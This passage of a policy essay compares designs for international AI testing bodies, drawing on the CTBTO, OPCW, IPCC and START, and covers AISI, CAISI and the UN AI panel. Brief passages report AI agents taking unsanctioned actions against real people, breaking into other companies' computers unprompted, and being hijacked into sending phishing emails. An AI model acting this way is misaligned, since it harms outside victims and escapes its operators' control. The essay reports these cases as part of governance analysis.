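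Voluntary access can also affect what testers are willing to publish. De Zoete attributes AISI's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers, and a harsh report could damage them. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding, though outsiders wouldn't necessarily know if a tester decided not to write a report. AISI did publish an incident report on one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

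### CAISSI goes quiet

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the American center, CAISSI, had stopped publishing its safety research and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

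Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, so their argument has some merit. But a bigger budget would do little for public confidence if the results stayed secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by the next month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, people outside the government can't tell which harms it tests for or how much evidence it wants before it acts.

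CAISI still issues some public guidance, including an October document, issued with two security agencies, on AI agents that escape control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance's central term, "control incident", means an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed action that breaks its operator's rules. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. A hijacked DeepSeek agent sending phishing emails, as some did in CAISI's simulated tests, is therefore not a control incident, but an American company's agent breaking into another company's computers unprompted is one.

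The agencies had a sound reason to separate the two, because they have different causes and need different remedies, though the victim may not care about the difference. Any later ranking of companies by their number of control incidents will depend on this definition and on what the staff consider "significant".

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, doesn't test models, so it doesn't need access to them. It reviews existing research and writes an annual summary for governments. Its mandate requires the summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

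UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, supply at most four of the 40. A panel chosen only for technical knowledge would probably have more Americans and Chinese. The General Assembly made a political choice, probably a wise one, to give up some of that knowledge so that more countries would trust the panel.

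The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favor. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Guterres presented the panel as an independent scientific body that would help countries with little AI expertise take part in the debate.

The panel's defenders have the stronger argument, since the panel may not even recommend policies, let alone dictate them. The US objection is more persuasive as a warning about what might follow, because governments that want binding rules will quote the panel's findings, but it gives no reason to think those findings will be wrong.

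The panel must make value choices even though it makes no recommendations. Its mandate covers both opportunities and risks, so the panel must decide how much space to give each. The mandate also excludes military uses, which let governments avoid an argument but leaves out some of the harms people fear most.

The panel's wording could also matter. "AI will displace workers" and "employers will replace workers with AI" can describe the same forecast. The first makes job losses sound like something the technology causes by itself, while the second identifies employers as people who could decide otherwise. A panel might prefer the first because it avoids blaming anyone, but readers could then conclude that nobody was responsible.

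## Which designs keep value choices out of experts' hands, or in the open?

When governments leave a value choice open, the people who run the tests or write the report usually make it. International bodies have tried several ways to prevent this, or at least to make the choice visible. Nobody designed these arrangements for AI, but most have run long enough to show which choices they shift to someone else, and to whom.

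### A mandate that nearly every state accepts

The simplest design limits an agency to harms that almost every government rejects, such as AI help with making nerve gas. The states that negotiate the treaty decide which harms count, so the staff never have to weigh mass murder against job losses or offensive speech. Supporters argue that such an agency needs few shared values, because governments with opposite views on free speech can still agree that nobody should release a plague. There is some evidence for this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) at the British summit in 2023.

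But states that agree about a harm can disagree about how likely it is, which error is worse, and how much to give up to prevent it. States A and B in the earlier example both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but reached opposite conclusions about a 20% risk.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a dispute over the drawbacks of inspection can leave a treaty without inspectors, even when hardly any government defends the weapons it bans. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' proprietary information. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program while bound by the treaty, until defectors exposed it.

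States can also dispute the facts. By the end of 2018, 193 states had joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, yet an article in War on the Rocks described "serious disagreements between member states on basic facts" at the body that enforces it.

A narrow mandate is still worth having because it has governments decide publicly, when they sign the treaty, which harms count. The agency's staff are left to decide questions of probability and error, unless another rule takes those decisions out of their hands.

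### Measurement without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) lets member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Its staff collect and analyze data from sensors around the world that detect shock waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. This is close to Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them. In September 2025 the treaty had 187 signatories but was not yet in force, so a preparatory commission was running the network provisionally, according to CTBTO (2025).

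North Korea's test of 3 September 2017 shows the procedure, which CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) sets out step by step:

1. At 03:30 UTC, 36 seismic stations contributed to an automatic detection, with an estimated magnitude of 5.8. Member states received the data immediately.
2. They received the first automatic analysis about an hour later, and more refined versions within four and six hours.
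3. On 5 September the staff issued a bulletin that human analysts had reviewed, using 131 seismic stations. They placed the event within an area of 109 square kilometers around North Korea's test site and called it "consistent with a man-made explosion". They also revised the magnitude to 6.1, which means that the ground had moved about twice as much as they first thought.
4. They then waited for radioactive xenon, because only airborne radioactivity could show that the explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's 2013 test, this had taken about 55 days.

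The CTBTO never detected xenon from North Korea's September 2017 explosion, and by April 2018 it thought there was very little chance that it would. By its own standard, the explosion therefore never qualified as nuclear. Governments did not need to wait for that evidence, because North Korea had announced the test. The CTBTO's staff did not follow this standard strictly, since the organization's own web page about the event is headed "September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test".

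Some judgement stays with the analysts, who must decide whether a signal looks more like an explosion or an earthquake. About eight minutes after the blast, for example, the sensors picked up a smaller event at roughly the same place. The analysts said it was not an explosion, and evidence later mounted that an underground cavity had collapsed. With a fainter signal, they would have had to choose between missing some tests and raising false alarms.

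Leaving the verdict to governments also favors those with their own experts. A small country without seismologists has the same right to judge as the United States, but it will probably adopt an ally's conclusion. If an AI agency published only test scores, many of its members would be in that position. The agency could help by training their staff and explaining what each score would mean under different assumptions.

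An AI agency would find it harder to copy the sensors. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not the state that caused them agrees, while evaluators need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

### A power to name the guilty

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) originally had less power to judge than it does now. During Syria's civil war, its fact-finders could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In 2015, the OPCW and the UN set up a joint team that could name the culprit, usually the Syrian military. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017, after the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

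In June 2018 Britain and 30 other countries proposed that the OPCW's staff identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. McLeish recounts in *Chemical weapons* that members defeated five amendments and then approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Russia objected that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could attribute responsibility to a state. Iran said the treaty gave the staff no such right, and Syria called the decision politicized. India and South Africa also voted against the proposal, so the opposition went beyond Syria's closest allies.

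The opponents had a reasonable legal concern, because a majority had given the staff a disputed new power without amending the treaty. But their argument would have left attribution to a Council in which Syria's main protector could block it.

The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, authorized investigators to name culprits but set no standard of proof. The investigators adopted "reasonable grounds" to believe, a standard that is common in international fact-finding and easier to meet than a criminal court's. Governments had therefore left the experts to decide how much error to tolerate.

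The OPCW's member states kept the final judgement for themselves. The investigators' fifth report, OPCW (2026), states that the investigators establish facts but cannot make final findings of non-compliance. It concludes that there are reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The team included staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. It used 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, consulted outside specialists who had not worked on the case before, and examined whether someone could have staged the scene. It also had to choose which attacks to investigate, weighing their severity, the chemical involved and how much reliable information existed.

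### What the new power did to the OPCW

Naming culprits made the organization's ordinary business more political. Members used to adopt the budget by consensus, but by 2021 it required drawn-out voting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of its 41 members for substantive decisions. In October 2018 it fell one vote short of approving a budget that paid for the new investigations. That November, members could not agree on a final document at the treaty review held every five years.

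| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Let staff identify perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passes |
| October 2018 | 2019 budget, in the Executive Council | 27 | 5 | 8 | Fails |
| November 2018 | 2019 budget, in the full conference | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passes |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passes |
| Late 2023 | 2024–2025 budget | 98 | 8 | 21 | Passes |
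| Late 2023 | Further measures on chemical weapons use | 69 | 10 | 45 | Passes |

The damage seems to have eased. FDD (2024), an American think tank that favors pressure on Russia, argues that Russia forced fewer and fewer votes after 2018, even after members suspended Syria. The table partly supports this, since votes against the budget fell from 27 to 8. But 45 states abstained on the 2023 measures, which suggests unease more than agreement. Russia had also lost influence. It missed a seat on the Executive Council by one vote in 2023, and received only 46 votes in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), Russia's envoy complained that a single military and political bloc now held more than a third of the seats. If he is right, that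 bloc can prevent any decision that needs two-thirds.

Discoveries in Syria have since supported the staff's doubts about its government. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The Executive Council restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The finds show that Syria's declaration was false, but they do not prove who dropped a particular cylinder.

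By late 2026 the greatest threat to this work was a budget shortfall caused largely by the United States, which had voted for the work. The OPCW was short a quarter of its $91 million budget, and the United States had paid only 20% of its contribution by October. The organization might have to pause destroying munitions in Syria, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

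### The dismissal of José Bustani

The United States had threatened to withhold its contribution before. In 2002, long before the OPCW could accuse anyone, it set out to remove the organization's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. It accused him of mismanagement and political bias, while critics thought it disliked his independence, according to the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. The Executive Council vote fell short of the required two-thirds. The American delegation then suggested it would withhold its dues, 22% of the budget, if Bustani stayed, the Sun Journal reported.

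On 22 April 2002 a special conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Brazil, Russia, China and Mexico were among those opposed, according to Brugger (2002). The conference chairman then praised Bustani for making the organization one of the foremost in disarmament (OPCW 2002), which is hard to reconcile with dismissing him for mismanagement. Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which set the decision aside in *Judgment No. 2232*, but the OPCW had already appointed a successor.

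A powerful member can therefore still force out the head of an agency that avoids verdicts. Better rules on dismissal would protect the agency more. Only a third of the OPCW's 145 members voted to remove Bustani, but that was enough because the rule counted only votes for and against. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, Washington would have needed 97 votes. An AI agency could adopt that rule and let a tribunal hear the charges before the vote.

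### Governments as editors

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the evidence and write the full reports. Government representatives then revise and approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. This moves choices of emphasis and wording in the summary from scientists to governments, while scientists keep control of the underlying report.

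*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits the IPCC's line-by-line approval with securing support from all 195 participating governments, and says the panel's assessments formed the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement. Once a government has approved a sentence, it can hardly dismiss that sentence as foreign propaganda. The paper also warns that approval is slow and that governments may influence what a summary emphasizes or softens.

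At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments approving a summary about cutting emissions removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some feared the grouping would affect later negotiations over who had to cut emissions. The graphs stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. In both cases the governments left material out rather than falsifying it, though one contentious meeting can't show how much governments usually change a summary before approving it.

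Under a consensus rule, countries leading in AI would probably block any sentence that embarrassed them or their companies. For instance, a summary might report that some models help with cyberattacks but leave out who made them.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a panel whose reports would need government approval, but no single government could veto them. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry would write an annual report, under a council of 40 member states elected by the General Assembly. The council could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, but any state could add a footnote of dissent. The council would aim for consensus in approving the whole report, but two-thirds would be enough.

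If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to agree to change a sentence. A state that disliked a finding could record its objection but couldn't remove the finding on its own. But 14 states could still block the whole report. Morse and colleagues chose this rule over the IPCC's consensus rule because AI changes quickly and the report has to appear every year. The IPCC's reports take six to seven years.

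Their proposal, however, leaves a large value choice with experts, even though they think the panel's work should be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". A working group of experts would produce an agreed definition of risk and suggest possible thresholds for it. Governments could then revise the result, but only by a two-thirds majority.

The General Assembly set up its AI panel without a council of governments. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Without a council, the panel's 40 experts are free from the kind of editing that happened in Berlin, but they alone choose what their report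 stresses.

### Politicians set the threshold, experts take the measurement

In another design, a representative body, such as a legislature or a council of states, makes the value choices before experts measure anything. It decides which harms count, how severe they must be, which attackers to assume and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Experts then estimate the probability of harm and publish their assumptions. The agency only has to compare their estimates with the body's decisions.

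Suppose a council decides that missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The rule for declaring danger then sets the threshold at 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The experts estimate a 4% chance that a model would contribute to an attack if the attackers are novices, and 15% if one of them is a trained biologist. If the council has told them to assume a trained biologist, the model crosses the threshold. Anyone who thinks this is too cautious can object to the council's assumption without blaming the scientists.

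The council would also need a rule for when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, such as a range of 6% to 14%. At the IAEA, a panel of experts proposed which error rates to accept, but here politicians would have to make that choice and defend it.

The UN's scientific committee on radiation, founded in 1955, comes closest to separating scientific assessment from value choices. Its experts, from 31 member states, evaluate radiation doses and their effects, while other bodies set the safety standards. Velasco and colleagues think this separation has preserved trust in the committee through geopolitical tensions. But the committee still makes judgements. When it declined to project deaths from low doses after Chernobyl, it decided for everyone that the uncertainty was too great. A stricter version of this design would have required it to publish a range and explain the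 assumptions behind each end.

Experts would keep some influence under any design. They choose how hard to work at drawing out a model's abilities, and an expert who knows the threshold is 10% might be tempted to raise an estimate from 9% to 11%. The agency could limit this by setting its methods before testing begins and having a second team repeat the work.

Getting politicians to choose an acceptable probability may be harder. California and New York specified 50 deaths but described the acceptable probability only in words. If a minister voted to tolerate a 1% chance of a catastrophe, critics would cite that figure after any disaster. But if governments don't set the number, experts or companies have to, as the OPCW's investigators had to set their own standard of proof. The agency's board would then have much the same discretion over what counts as "dangerous" as the IAEA's Board has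 over what counts as non-compliance.

### Testers from rival states

An agency could also have evaluators from rival states test models together. If American and Chinese testers agree about a model, neither government can easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. If they disagree, they can compare their assumptions to see where those differ.

The United States and Russia did something similar under the START treaties, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each sent inspectors to the other's sites. A joint commission of officials from both countries handled disputes, meeting in confidence and deciding by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, it resolved the disputes over the first treaty. But the arrangement depended on both governments wanting it. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. The next year, it suspended its participation because of Western support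 for Ukraine.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem with AI models than it was with missiles. A Soviet officer could count American missiles without learning how to build one, but a tester who finds a prompt that makes a model design a pathogen can take that knowledge home. Washington was reluctant to let even British testers see new American models before American testers did. Rival states could write a test together, and each state's team could run it on that state's models while the others watched. They would then share the scores but not the most dangerous answers. Outsiders would have to trust a summary of the results, though one signed by both Washington and Beijing would deserve more trust than most.

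### Dissent, review and delay

Published dissent can show where an assessment depends on judgement. Morse and colleagues would let states add footnotes and would have the experts include all credible positions. To discourage objections made only to cast doubt, an agency could require dissenters to name the assumption they reject and give the estimate they would use instead. Readers would then see a specific disagreement, such as "We assumed a less skilled attacker and got 4%", rather than a general claim that "the evidence is inconclusive".

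Thresholds also need regular review, because both AI and people's tolerance for risk will change. But scheduling a review doesn't guarantee a decision, as the OPCW's members found in 2018. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, has a similar weakness because it works by consensus. Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to its control lists.

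A treaty should specify what happens if a review of the threshold ends without agreement. If the old threshold stays in force, any state that likes it has a reason to block agreement. If it expires, states that want no limit have a reason to do so. Governments might accept a compromise in which the old threshold stays unless a two-thirds vote replaces it.

These safeguards take time. The council that Morse and colleagues proposed would meet three times a year, so a developer could wait about four months if the council had to vote on each model. Setting thresholds in advance would avoid most of that delay, because governments would need to meet only to change a threshold or decide what to do when a model crossed one. The agency could also copy the CTBTO's timetable, sending governments its first results immediately and, a few days later, a version that people have checked. Dissenting opinions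 could follow without delaying the warning.
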